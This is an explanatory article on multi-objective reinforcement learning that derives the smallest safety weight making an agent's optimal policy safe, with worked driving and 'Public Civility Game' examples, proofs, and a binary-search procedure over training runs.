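# Finding the smallest safety weight in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what the search costs

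## What a safety weight is and why the smallest one is sought

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers often want the agent to do its task without causing harm. They commonly give one reward for the task and another for safety, multiply the safety reward by a constant called the safety weight, and add the two together. If the weight is too small, an agent that maximises the sum will accept some harm in exchange for a better result at the task. If it is very large, the agent may learn slowly, or learn little beyond avoiding harm. Researchers have therefore looked for the smallest weight that is still enough to prevent harm. Their usual method is to train the agent from scratch at one trial weight after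 another, which takes a lot of computation.

### Two rewards and one number

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states (where the car and the cyclist are, and how fast each is moving), a set of actions (steering, accelerating, braking), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule the car uses to choose its actions. A training run is one complete process of learning a policy, with the settings held fixed.

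The rewards of one journey add up to a return. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below one, applied once for every step of delay. Traffic is partly random, so the same policy earns different returns on different days, and what counts is the average, or expected return:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the average runs over all the journeys that the policy $\pi$ might produce.

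If the car has two rewards, each policy has two expected returns, a task return and a safety return. The policies then no longer form a ranking, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. One policy is faster, another is safer, and neither is better until somebody supplies a function that turns the pair into a single number. The simplest such function is a weighted sum, which gives the scalarised reward:

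$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{safety}}$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the returns combine in the same way: $V = V_{\text{task}} + w\,V_{\text{safety}}$. An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise $R$ without being adapted to handle two objectives. Vamplew and colleagues say this is simple to implement, but warn that a weighted sum may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

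This example uses invented figures to show the effect of $w$. The car gets a task reward for arriving early. Its safety reward is −1 for every second within a metre and a half of the cyclist and −50 for a collision. Suppose only four policies are serious candidates.

| Policy | Task return | Safety return | Chance of collision | Optimal for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes at once, at speed | 10 | −6 | 3% | below 0.5 |
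| Overtakes slowly, leaving more room | 8 | −2 | 1% | 0.5 to 2 |
| Waits for a wide gap, then overtakes | 5 | −0.5 | 0% | 2 to 8 |
| Stays far behind all the way | 1 | 0 | 0% | above 8 |

At $w = 1$ the four scalarised returns are 4, 6, 4.5 and 1, so a perfect learner overtakes slowly. At $w = 3$ they are −8, 2, 3.5 and 1, so the learner waits for the gap. The weight has meaning only relative to the units of the two rewards. Doubling every task reward, for example, moves the boundaries in the last column to 1, 4 and 16. Nobody can therefore compare a weight of 2.5 in one environment with a weight of 10 in another.

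### Three meanings of "safe"

The threshold weight is the value of $w$ above which every optimal policy of the scalarised problem is safe. The table lists three candidates because "safe policy" has at least three meanings in the literature.

In one sense, a policy is safe if no other policy has a higher safety return. Several policies may tie, and the designer then wants the one with the highest task return, called the safety-first policy. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar formally defined this policy in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Because they worked in machine ethics, they call it the "ethical-optimal" policy and call the multiplier the ethical weight. In their small worked example, an agent on the way to its goal finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish at a neighbour, get rid of it without hitting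 anyone, or push it to a bin. Pushing it to the bin becomes the only optimal policy once the weight exceeds 0.7. For the car, staying far behind is the only policy with the highest safety return, and the threshold is 8.

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser standard. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compared seven ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of the most popular requires the expected total cost to stay within a fixed limit, where cost is safety reward with the sign reversed. If the limit for the car is 2, overtaking slowly counts as safe, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

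A limit of this kind applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy example in which the agent can stop or repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy repeats the action each time with probability $c/(1+c)$, which is $5/6$ for $c = 5$. Average damage is then exactly 5, but about a third of episodes exceed the limit, and about one in seven does more than twice the permitted damage. Stricter formulations require the limit to hold in every episode, which Wachi and colleagues say usually lowers task reward.

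Other formulations cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A cap on the expected number of unsafe steps also caps this probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of such steps. But a cap on the probability doesn't guarantee the same cap on expected steps, since a policy that rarely enters an unsafe state may stay there for many steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two constraints as related but not equivalent.

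In the remaining sense, there is no set limit, and a safe policy is one with the lowest achievable probability of disaster. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy safe if, from every starting state, no other policy has a smaller chance of ending in an unsafe state. In the car's case, two policies never collide, and the threshold is 2. The paper has a more demanding target, the smallest penalty that works whatever the task rewards are (the "Minmax penalty"). This penalty covers only unsafe states that end the episode.

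The thresholds of 8 and 2 differ because the car's safety reward also penalises closeness. If that reward were −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the safety return would equal minus the probability of a collision, and the policies with the highest safety return would be those with the lowest risk. Real safety rewards usually include other terms. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Safety embedding* (2025), trained a simulated car with a penalty of 2000 for crashing or leaving the road, plus small bonuses at every step, up to 0.625 in all, for keeping to the centre of the right-hand lane. At a safety weight of 5.7, the trained car never crashed in evaluation, but it never reached its destination either. The penalty for driving at 10 km/h was 0.35 per step, less than the lane bonuses that slow driving made easy to collect, so the car drove well below the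 minimum speed of 20 km/h.

That car was perfectly safe if crashes are the only measure. The weight alone does not seem to explain the result, because the same weight on a harder stretch of road produced a car that reached the goal in 98% of episodes. The authors suspect that learning had settled into a poor local solution, and they plan to raise the penalty for slowness.

### Where the problem came from

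The version with a safety limit has the longest history. Wachi and colleagues trace it to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s on constrained Markov decision processes, where a Lagrange multiplier attached to the limit serves as the weight $w$. Multi-objective reinforcement learning developed alongside it, but aimed to find good policies for every trade-off a user might prefer. As late as 2019, Horie, Matsui, Moriyama and colleagues wrote in *Multi-objective safe reinforcement learning* that they knew of no study that had examined the relationship between the two fields to apply safe methods to multi-objective tasks.

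Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first treated the search for a smallest weight as a problem in its own right in a 2021 paper. Machine ethics researchers had been adding weighted ethical rewards for years with no guarantee that the agent would learn to behave ethically. The group proved that a sufficient weight exists under a mild condition. They then extended the method to several agents in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023). In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), Rodríguez Soto set out the view behind this work, in which the designer controls the rewards and leaves the learning to the agent. This view comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets rules and payments so that self-interested participants do what the designer wants.

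*An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) introduced deep learning, which uses large neural networks, to this line of work. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) added a version based on binary search. The driving experiment, also from 2025, applied the idea to safety rather than ethics.

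### Why not simply use a large weight

In theory, a designer who wants the safety-first policy could pick an enormous weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper on ethical environments that any weight above the threshold gives the intended result. The 2024 paper by Mayoral Macau and colleagues gives three reasons for seeking the minimum: rewards may cost money to provide, the design should interfere as little as possible, and large rewards destabilise deep learning. The 2025 paper repeats only the first and third.

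The argument from cost makes sense if the reward is a real payment, such as a subsidy. Both papers use a gathering game in which simulated agents, some far better at it than others, collect apples to survive. An agent earns an ethical reward of 0.7 for each apple it gives away once it has enough. In the larger version of the 2024 experiment, the five agents together collected an ethical return of about 37 per episode, whether the weight in training was 10 or 2.6. Multiplied by the weight, that return would cost a real payer about 367 units at the higher weight and 97 at the lower one. In a simulation, though, a reward is only a number and costs nothing, and neither paper describes a case in which anyone pays. A fine, however large, also costs nothing if the agent never commits the offence.

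The strength of the second reason depends on what the designer means by "safe". The 2024 paper gives this reason one sentence, by analogy with AI safety research. Under the safety-first definition, a perfect learner behaves equally well at every weight above the threshold, so a larger weight interferes only with the reward function. The reason is much stronger under a safety limit. The car with a limit of 2 needs a weight just above 0.5 and earns a task return of 8. With a weight of 3, it waits for a gap, which cuts the task return to 5 and provides more safety than the limit requires. If the aim is the lowest chance of collision, raising the weight from 2.1 to 9 cuts the task return from 5 to 1 without preventing any more collisions.

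The third reason is that learners are imperfect, as all large ones are in practice. A neural network's corrections grow with its prediction errors, which grow with the rewards, so very large rewards can produce corrections large enough to make learning break down. Dividing the whole scalarised reward by a constant easily fixes this part of the problem without changing the ranking of policies, but errors in the safety estimate can still obscure the task reward. At $w = 100$, an error of 0.1 in the car's estimate of its safety return shifts the total by 10, which is as much as the fastest policy earns from the task.

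In the gathering game, a weight nearly four times too large made the task return only about 7% worse. With five agents, the summed task return was −1223 at a weight of 10 and −1142 at 2.6. With three agents, it was −619 at 10 and −577 at 2.8. Every agent survived in every evaluation, at both the large and small weights. The paper reports no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the difference in return may be chance.

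In the 2025 paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues settled on weights of 2.5 and about 1.7 for the two versions of the game. They found that weights of 5 or more lowered the task return and raised the ethical return only marginally. Above the exact threshold, the ethical return is already at its maximum. Their test accepted any policy whose total ethical return came within 4 of the target, so the small rise may mean that the chosen weights are somewhat below the threshold. In that case, some of the lost task return may have been necessary for the ethical gain.

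Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide better evidence that oversized penalties do harm. They trained an agent to cross a small grid without falling into lava, using penalties between 0 and 5, and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones made learning take longer to converge. The agent stored its estimates in a table, so neural networks did not cause the slowdown.

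There are cases where a generous weight will do. Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), obtain a sufficient penalty from a short calculation, with no search. In their model an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step for ever. Suppose task rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to disaster within $H$ steps. The reckless agent earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, whereas the careful one can count on at least $r_{\min}$ throughout. Comparing the two discounted sums, the safe action wins whenever

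$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 100$, any $C$ above about 1.7 suffices. The bound covers the worst case and may be far larger than needed, but that does little harm in a problem small enough to solve exactly, where the rewards are free and the designer wants the safest policy. Even Mayoral Macau and colleagues first train with a large weight of 10 to obtain the well-behaved policy against which they judge smaller weights. That policy committed no unethical acts in 1000 simulations.

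Setting the weight just above the threshold also carries a risk, because the safe policy is then barely better than the next-best one. In the rubbish example, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, where the threshold is 0.7. The ethical policy then has a scalarised return of 2.294 and the next-best policy 2.270, a gap of 0.024. At a weight of 2, the gap would be 3.12. Their simple learner still found the right policy, but the environment was very small. A neural network with noisier estimates could easily miss the smaller gap, and the 2025 paper on ethical environments assumes that outsiders will train in them with algorithms the designer does not know. The designer therefore needs a margin above the threshold, and it has to be wider for less precise learners.

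## Why a threshold weight exists and when no weight is enough

In the cycling example, the best policy changed at weights of 0.5, 2 and 8. Those weights come from simple geometry. Each policy has a task return $T$ and a safety return $S$, neither of which depends on the weight $w$. Its scalarised return, $T + wS$, is therefore a straight line in $w$ that starts at height $T$ and has slope $S$. The car that overtakes at speed has the line $10 - 6w$, which starts high and drops steeply. The car that stays far behind has a flat line at 1.

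### The highest line at each weight

At any weight, a perfect learner finds the policy whose line is highest there. From left to right, the highest lines form a chain of straight pieces called the upper envelope, with a corner wherever the best policy changes. For the car, the pieces have slopes of −6, −2, −0.5 and 0. The policies whose lines are highest at some weight make up the convex hull, and no other policy is best at any weight.

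A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many lines to compare, though the number can be large. Ten states and four actions allow about a million deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. Policies that act partly at random cannot raise the envelope, because their returns are averages of deterministic policies' returns, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

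Khairy, Balaprakash and Cai (2020) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They started from the recursive equation for the value of a state and showed that every operation in it preserves a piecewise-linear convex shape, meaning one whose slope never decreases from left to right. The slope of the envelope is the safety return of the best policy, so the safety return never decreases as the safety weight grows.

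### Why safety never falls as the weight rises

A few lines of algebra prove this without the picture. Take two weights, $w_1 < w_2$, and let policy 1 be optimal at $w_1$ and policy 2 at $w_2$. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

$$T_1 + w_1 S_1 \ge T_2 + w_1 S_2$$

$$T_2 + w_2 S_2 \ge T_1 + w_2 S_1$$

Add the two inequalities. The task returns cancel, which leaves

$$(w_2 - w_1)(S_2 - S_1) \ge 0$$

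The first bracket is positive, so $S_2$ is at least as large as $S_1$. Substituting this into the first inequality shows that the task return never rises as the weight increases.

Binary search depends on this result because it lets each test eliminate one side of the range. If a weight of 4 yields an unsafe optimal policy, every optimal policy at a smaller weight is also unsafe, so the designer can rule out everything below 4. If all the optimal policies at 4 are safe, so are those at every larger weight, and the designer only needs to search below 4.

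Engineers who design communication networks use the same reasoning. *Staying Alive* (2013), a paper on sensor networks, justifies its search over the multiplier with lemmas that Beutler and Ross proved in 1985. *Integrated Push-and-Pull Update Model for Goal-Oriented Effective Communication* (2024) uses bisection to find the smallest multiplier that keeps costs within a limit. Both methods compute the optimal policy at each trial weight. A training run only approximates that policy, so a larger weight can result in higher costs.

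The proof covers only the expected safety return. For example, one car always passes too close to the cyclist but never hits anyone, and has a task return of 9 and a safety return of −2. Another car swings wide into the oncoming lane and has a 3% chance of a collision, with returns of 8 and −1.5. Above a safety weight of 2, the second car's policy has the higher weighted return, so raising the weight past 2 produces more collisions. A designer who judges policies by their collisions can rely on binary search only if the safety reward penalises collisions alone.

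The safety return also rises in jumps as the weight increases. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the constrained cost stays constant between corners and drops only at them. In the original example, no weight near 8 gives the car a behavior between waiting for a wide gap and never overtaking.

### The existence theorem

The safety return never falls as the safety weight increases, but this alone does not guarantee that it reaches its maximum. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021 that it does reach its maximum at some finite weight if an ethical policy exists. They relate this condition to the principle "ought implies can" in moral philosophy.

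The ethical objective has two parts, a penalty for breaking norms and a reward for praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy must have the highest possible return on both. Some environments have no such policy, such as those where the only way to do a good deed is to break a norm. With a single safety reward and a finite problem, this requirement can always be met, because some policy must have the highest safety return. That return may still be poor. If every route carries a 2% risk of a collision, no weight will bring the risk below 2%.

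The proof eliminates unethical policies by increasing the weight. At a small weight, an unethical policy may score higher than the ethical one because it earns more task reward. But it earns less ethical reward, so its advantage shrinks as the weight increases, and above some weight it always scores lower. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these weights is the largest, and above it only ethical policies can be optimal. These all have the same ethical return, so the optimal policy is the one with the highest task return, which is the safety-first policy.

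The same argument shows how large the threshold is. Let $T^*$ and $S^*$ be the returns of the safety-first policy. It beats an unsafe policy $\pi$ when $T^* + wS^* > T_\pi + wS_\pi$, and rearranging this for $w$ gives a ratio. The threshold weight is the largest such ratio:

$$w^* = \max_{\pi \text{ unsafe}} \frac{T_\pi - T^*}{S^* - S_\pi}$$

The top of the fraction is the task return that the agent gains by being unsafe, and the bottom is the safety return it loses. If no unsafe policy gains task return, any positive weight is enough.

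For the car, the safety-first policy has a task return of 1 and a safety return of 0. The ratio is 9/6 = 1.5 for overtaking at speed, 7/2 = 3.5 for overtaking slowly and 4/0.5 = 8 for waiting for a gap. The threshold is therefore 8, set by the least dangerous of the three policies. A weight just above 1.5 is enough to rule out overtaking at speed, the most dangerous. A very small risk can make the threshold very large. If a car could gain one unit of task return by adding one in a million to its chance of a collision, and a collision had a penalty of 50, the ratio would be 20,000.

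Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, shortened the calculation by comparing the safety-first policy with only one other, the policy on the convex hull with the next-highest ethical return. The second policy must be on the hull. A car policy with returns of 1.2 and −0.1 would be safer than waiting for a gap and less safe than staying far behind, but its line never reaches the top of the envelope. Using its ratio of 2 would set the weight far below the true threshold of 8.

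The theorem also requires the problem to be finite. Suppose a car can exceed a perfectly safe speed by any amount $x$, which earns $x$ from the task and $-x^2$ in safety. The scalarised return $x - wx^2$ is highest at $x = 1/(2w)$, which is 0.05 at a weight of 10 and 0.0005 at a weight of 1000, but never zero. The ratio in the formula is $1/x$, which has no maximum, so no finite weight gives the safety-first policy. A finite weight can still meet a safety limit in this example. The safety penalty at the optimum is $1/(4w^2)$, so the smallest weight that meets a limit of 0.01 is 5.

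### The Public Civility Game

The Public Civility Game, the rubbish example from the 2021 paper, illustrates the calculation with published numbers. The agent receives 20 at its goal and −1 at every other step. Throwing the rubbish at the neighbour subtracts 10 from the norm reward, and putting it in the bin adds 10 to the praise reward. Three policies are each optimal for some weight.

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Optimal for $w$ |
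|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| Regimented: clears the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | from 0.7 |

One weight multiplies both ethical rewards, so the lines for the Unethical, Regimented and Ethical policies are $4.67 - 10w$, $2.27$ and $0.59 + 2.4w$. The Unethical and Regimented lines cross where $10w = 2.40$, at $w = 0.24$. The Regimented and Ethical lines cross where $2.4w = 1.68$, at $w = 0.7$. The formula gives a ratio of $4.08/12.4 \approx 0.33$ for the Unethical policy and $1.68/2.4 = 0.7$ for the Regimented policy, so the threshold is the larger ratio, 0.7.

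Every weight above 0.7 works, but 0.7 itself doesn't, so there is no smallest sufficient weight. At exactly 0.7, the Regimented and Ethical policies both have a scalarised return of 2.27, and a learner that maximises this return may settle on either. A designer who only wanted the neighbour to go unharmed could use a weight just above 0.24.

The threshold depends on the agent's discount factor, $\gamma$. The published returns fit $\gamma = 0.7$, with the three policies reaching the goal after three, four and five steps. The Ethical policy arrives one step later than the Regimented one. For these two policies and these rewards, the crossing point is $2.1 - 2\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the crossing point from 0.7 to 0.3, because a more patient agent loses less by arriving late.

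The threshold also depends on the reward scale, as it did for the car. In the 2022 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues made the ethical rewards ten times smaller and added randomness to the neighbour's movements, and the threshold rose to 7. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, applied the theory to a Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts, and found the method effective whatever the size of the punishment, since a larger weight makes up for a smaller punishment.

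### Why the weight must work in every state

The table gives returns from the agent's starting position. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the ethical policy to have the highest weighted return from every state, which can raise the threshold considerably.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, ran their algorithm on a simulated delivery robot. The robot has to carry a package across a bridge without pushing anyone off, and must rescue people who fall into the water. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the usual starting position, but starting from any state required 3.56. The higher weight was needed for a state where the robot is about to deliver its package and must turn back to save someone. Because the delivery reward is so close, the rescue has to be worth much more to outweigh it.

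A state that the safe policy sometimes visits from the start cannot cause such a gap, however rare the visits are. If an agent misbehaves only in that state, the probability of reaching it scales both the expected gain in task return and the expected loss in safety return. The probability cancels from their ratio, so the calculation from the start already accounts for everything the agent could gain there relative to what it would lose. The extra requirement matters for states that the safe policy never reaches by itself. A robot could still end up in one if somebody moved it, if it started work somewhere else, or if it made a mistake that the model doesn't include.

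Dargasz then trained an agent from random starting states at a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated 3.56. In 1000 test episodes it delivered every package, pushed nobody into the water and carried out 874 rescues. Not every episode requires a rescue, so the rescue count doesn't show how often the agent failed to rescue someone.

Part of the high threshold may also be an artefact of ending the episode at delivery, which makes it impossible to deliver first and rescue afterwards. In a related test, an agent trained at a weight of 2.39 walked around the delivery point to avoid stepping on it before the rescue. Dargasz thinks the rule for ending episodes is the likely cause. A working robot would carry on after a delivery, so it might need a smaller weight.

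A single policy can meet the requirement in every state when safety has strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that there is always a policy that is best from every state at once in problems with a lexicographic order, where a lower objective counts only among policies that are equal on the higher ones. Problems with a limit may have no such policy. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives an example with a limited equipment budget in which the best policy depends on where the agent starts. The state doesn't record how much of the budget the agent has committed elsewhere, so the agent can't choose its action in one state independently of the others.

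### The ranking below the best policy

The existence theorem covers only optimal policies, but a real learner may stop at a suboptimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require the scalarised reward to rank all policies correctly, so that a learner choosing between two imperfect policies also prefers the safer one. They prove that no scalar reward can do this for a lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that already rank policies identically.

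The car could also never set off, a policy with a task return of −4 and a safety return of 0. A strict priority for safety ranks this policy above waiting for a gap, which has a safety return of −0.5. But even at a weight of 9, which is above the threshold, never setting off scores −4 and waiting for a gap scores 0.5. A learner that hasn't discovered how to follow the cyclist at a distance would therefore choose to wait for a gap, the less safe of the two policies.

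A weight above 18 would rank this pair correctly, but other pairs would still be in the wrong order. A car that stays far behind on nearly every journey, and very occasionally overtakes at speed, has a safety return just below 0 and a task return just above 1. Whatever the weight, such a car outscores the one that refuses to move if it overtakes rarely enough. The threshold weight only ensures that the right policy ranks first, so it is enough only if the learner finds that policy.

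### Safety limits that fall between two policies

A designer who sets a limit on expected cost faces a different problem. Suppose that in the Public Civility Game the expected norm penalty may be as high as 4. The Unethical policy has a penalty of 10, which is too much. The Regimented policy has none, and leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy is a random mixture: before each journey, the agent chooses the Unethical policy with probability 40% and the Regimented policy with probability 60%. The expected penalty is exactly 4, and the task return is

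$$0.4 \times 4.67 + 0.6 \times 2.27 = 3.23$$

No weight makes this mixture the only optimum. The Unethical policy is the only optimum below 0.24, and the Regimented policy is the only optimum from just above 0.24 up to 0.7. At exactly 0.24, both policies and every mixture of them score 2.27, including a mixture with 90% Unethical journeys, so maximizing the score does not favor the 40:60 split. The designer can still satisfy the limit by setting the weight just above 0.24, but the task return is then 0.96 lower than the mixture's.

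*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that training with the right fixed multiplier solves a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may need randomness unless its limit is close to the best or worst achievable value. The safety-first policy has the highest safety return, so it falls under this exception.

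With one limit, an optimal solution needs to randomize between at most two deterministic policies, according to *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*. The two ends of the final bracket in a binary search give these policies, one that breaks the limit and one that respects it. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) applies this method to a required probability of staying safe, and proves that the mixture's shortfall from the best possible result shrinks at least exponentially with the number of search steps.

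Hugh Everett described the general situation in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, although it may not find one. Similarly, a policy that is optimal at some safety weight is always the best policy for the level of safety it reaches. If another policy were at least as safe and earned more from the task, it would also have a higher scalarised return. The method may fail when the required level of safety is one that no policy optimal at any weight reaches.

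Designers who don't want an agent that chooses between policies at random lose more. Suppose the car can also overtake at medium speed, with returns of 6.5 and −1.5. If the limit on expected cost is 1.5, this is the best policy without randomness, and clearly better than waiting for a gap, which earns 5. But its line lies below the envelope at every weight, so a search over weights will never find it. It comes closest at a weight of 2, where it scores 3.5 and both slow overtaking and waiting score 4. A mixture of two-thirds slow overtaking and one-third waiting would earn 7 at the same expected cost, so medium speed is useful only to designers who reject mixtures.

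With more than one requirement, sometimes no choice of weights satisfies them all. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that patrols two regions on either side of a base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

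If a deterministic policy depends only on the agent's position, the agent always leaves the base in the same direction, so in the long run it neglects one region completely. Changing the weights only changes which region it neglects. If presence in each of the three places earns the same reward, every policy ties, and the agent could stay in one region forever without losing any reward. The existence theorem doesn't apply here because no policy has the highest return for both regions at once. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continually changing the weights while the agent acts.

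### Limits on single episodes

The 40:60 mixture keeps to its limit only on average. On 40% of journeys the agent still throws rubbish at the neighbour.

A weighted sum cannot distinguish harm concentrated in a few episodes from harm spread evenly across them if the average is the same. If one agent does harm once in every episode and another does harm ten times in every tenth episode, with equal task returns, their average scalarised returns are the same at every weight. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, make this objection to linear weights in general, including in the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. They argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

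The researchers tested this in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One group of agents trained with fixed weights on a penalty for killing. Another had a limit on the average number of kills, with a weight that adjusted automatically. A third maximised a score calculated separately for each episode. With an allowance of one kill, this score kept almost all the game return after one kill and almost none after two. For example, a return of 34 would give a score of about 33 with one kill and about −2 with two. These agents could also see their running totals for the episode, because the right action depends on how much of the allowance is left.

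All the methods reached about the same trade-off between average return and average kills. The differences appeared in single episodes:

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

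The comparison seems to put the fixed-weight agent at a disadvantage, though Singh and colleagues describe it as generous to that agent because its return was higher. On a shared trade-off, a higher return goes with more kills, so part of the gap comes from comparing agents at different points on that trade-off. A weight of 0.1 also penalized the agent only 1 per kill, when a kill was worth about 2.5 in the game. A fixed-weight agent with a return of 32.9 averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

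The comparison with the limit on the average is fairer because the returns were almost equal, and the difference was small. It was much larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. There, the agents with a score for each episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for those with a limit on the average. However, each setting had only three training runs, and one run in the wood-cutting task collapsed.

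Fixed-weight agents that could see the same running totals did not achieve the tighter control, which suggests that the objective made the difference. No search over safety weights can produce that control, because the fixed-weight objective depends on the average at every weight. For some limits, the average is the right thing to control. Singh and colleagues mention power and bandwidth, where a saving on one day makes up for an excess on another.

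The objection also doesn't apply if the designer wants no violations at all. The number of violations can't be negative, so an average of zero means that practically every episode has none. In a finite problem, a large enough weight will achieve this if any policy can. In the animal-killing task, agents with the strictest fixed weights brought kills close to zero with a mean return of 30.9 to 31.0. Agents trained on a per-episode score with no allowance for violations also brought kills close to zero, with a mean return of 30.9.

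## Binary search with a full training run at each step

A designer rarely has a table of every policy's returns from which to calculate the threshold, but can choose a weight, train an agent with it and check whether the resulting policy is safe. With a perfect learner, safety never falls as the weight rises, so each check rules out every weight on one side of the one tried. Binary search tries the middle of the remaining range, so each training run halves that range.

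The search starts from a bracket, an interval whose lower end is too small a weight and whose upper end is large enough. The designer trains an agent from scratch at the midpoint and tests its policy. If the policy passes, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Each step halves the bracket and keeps the threshold inside it. The search stops once the width is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, and it returns the upper end because the lower end is too small. An initial bracket of width $B$ takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ training runs, rounded up. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) gives the procedure as a short program called the Ethical Weight Finder.

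### A worked run

The Public Civility Game has a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the designer doesn't know this, starts with a bracket from 0 to 1, and sets a tolerance of 0.05. The test is whether the trained agent takes the rubbish to the bin, as the Ethical policy does. The last column shows the gap between the scalarised returns of the best and next-best policies.

| Trial weight | Best policy | Result | New bracket | Lead over next-best policy |
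|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Regimented | fails | 0.5 to 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | Ethical | passes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.625 | Regimented | fails | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.6875 | Regimented | fails | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.71875 | Ethical | passes | 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 0.045 |

After five training runs, the search returns 0.71875.

The trials get harder as the bracket narrows. At a weight of 0.5, the Regimented policy is ahead of the Ethical policy by 0.48, and even an imprecise learner will find it. At 0.6875 it is ahead by only 0.03, so a learner with noisy estimates could easily settle on the Ethical policy and pass the test by luck. The search would then return 0.6875 or less, and a better learner trained at that weight would not put the rubbish in the bin.

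If the trial at 0.75 fails because training went badly, the search then tries only larger weights. The next three trials pass, and it returns 0.78125, which is safe but slightly larger than necessary. If the trial at 0.5 passes by luck, the search then tries only smaller weights. Those trials all fail, and it returns 0.5, which is too small. The search never retests a weight, so it can't correct either mistake. A designer could guard against accepting a weight that is too small by training a few more agents at the returned weight before relying on it.

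### Setting the upper end of the bracket

The lower end can usually be zero, since an agent with no safety reward has no reason to be safe. The upper end is harder to choose. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave it to the designer's knowledge of the environment, and their program never trains an agent at that weight. If the threshold lies above the upper end, every trial fails and the program returns the upper end, which is too low. With a bracket from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 0.2, for instance, the trials at 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on would all fail, and the program would return 10.

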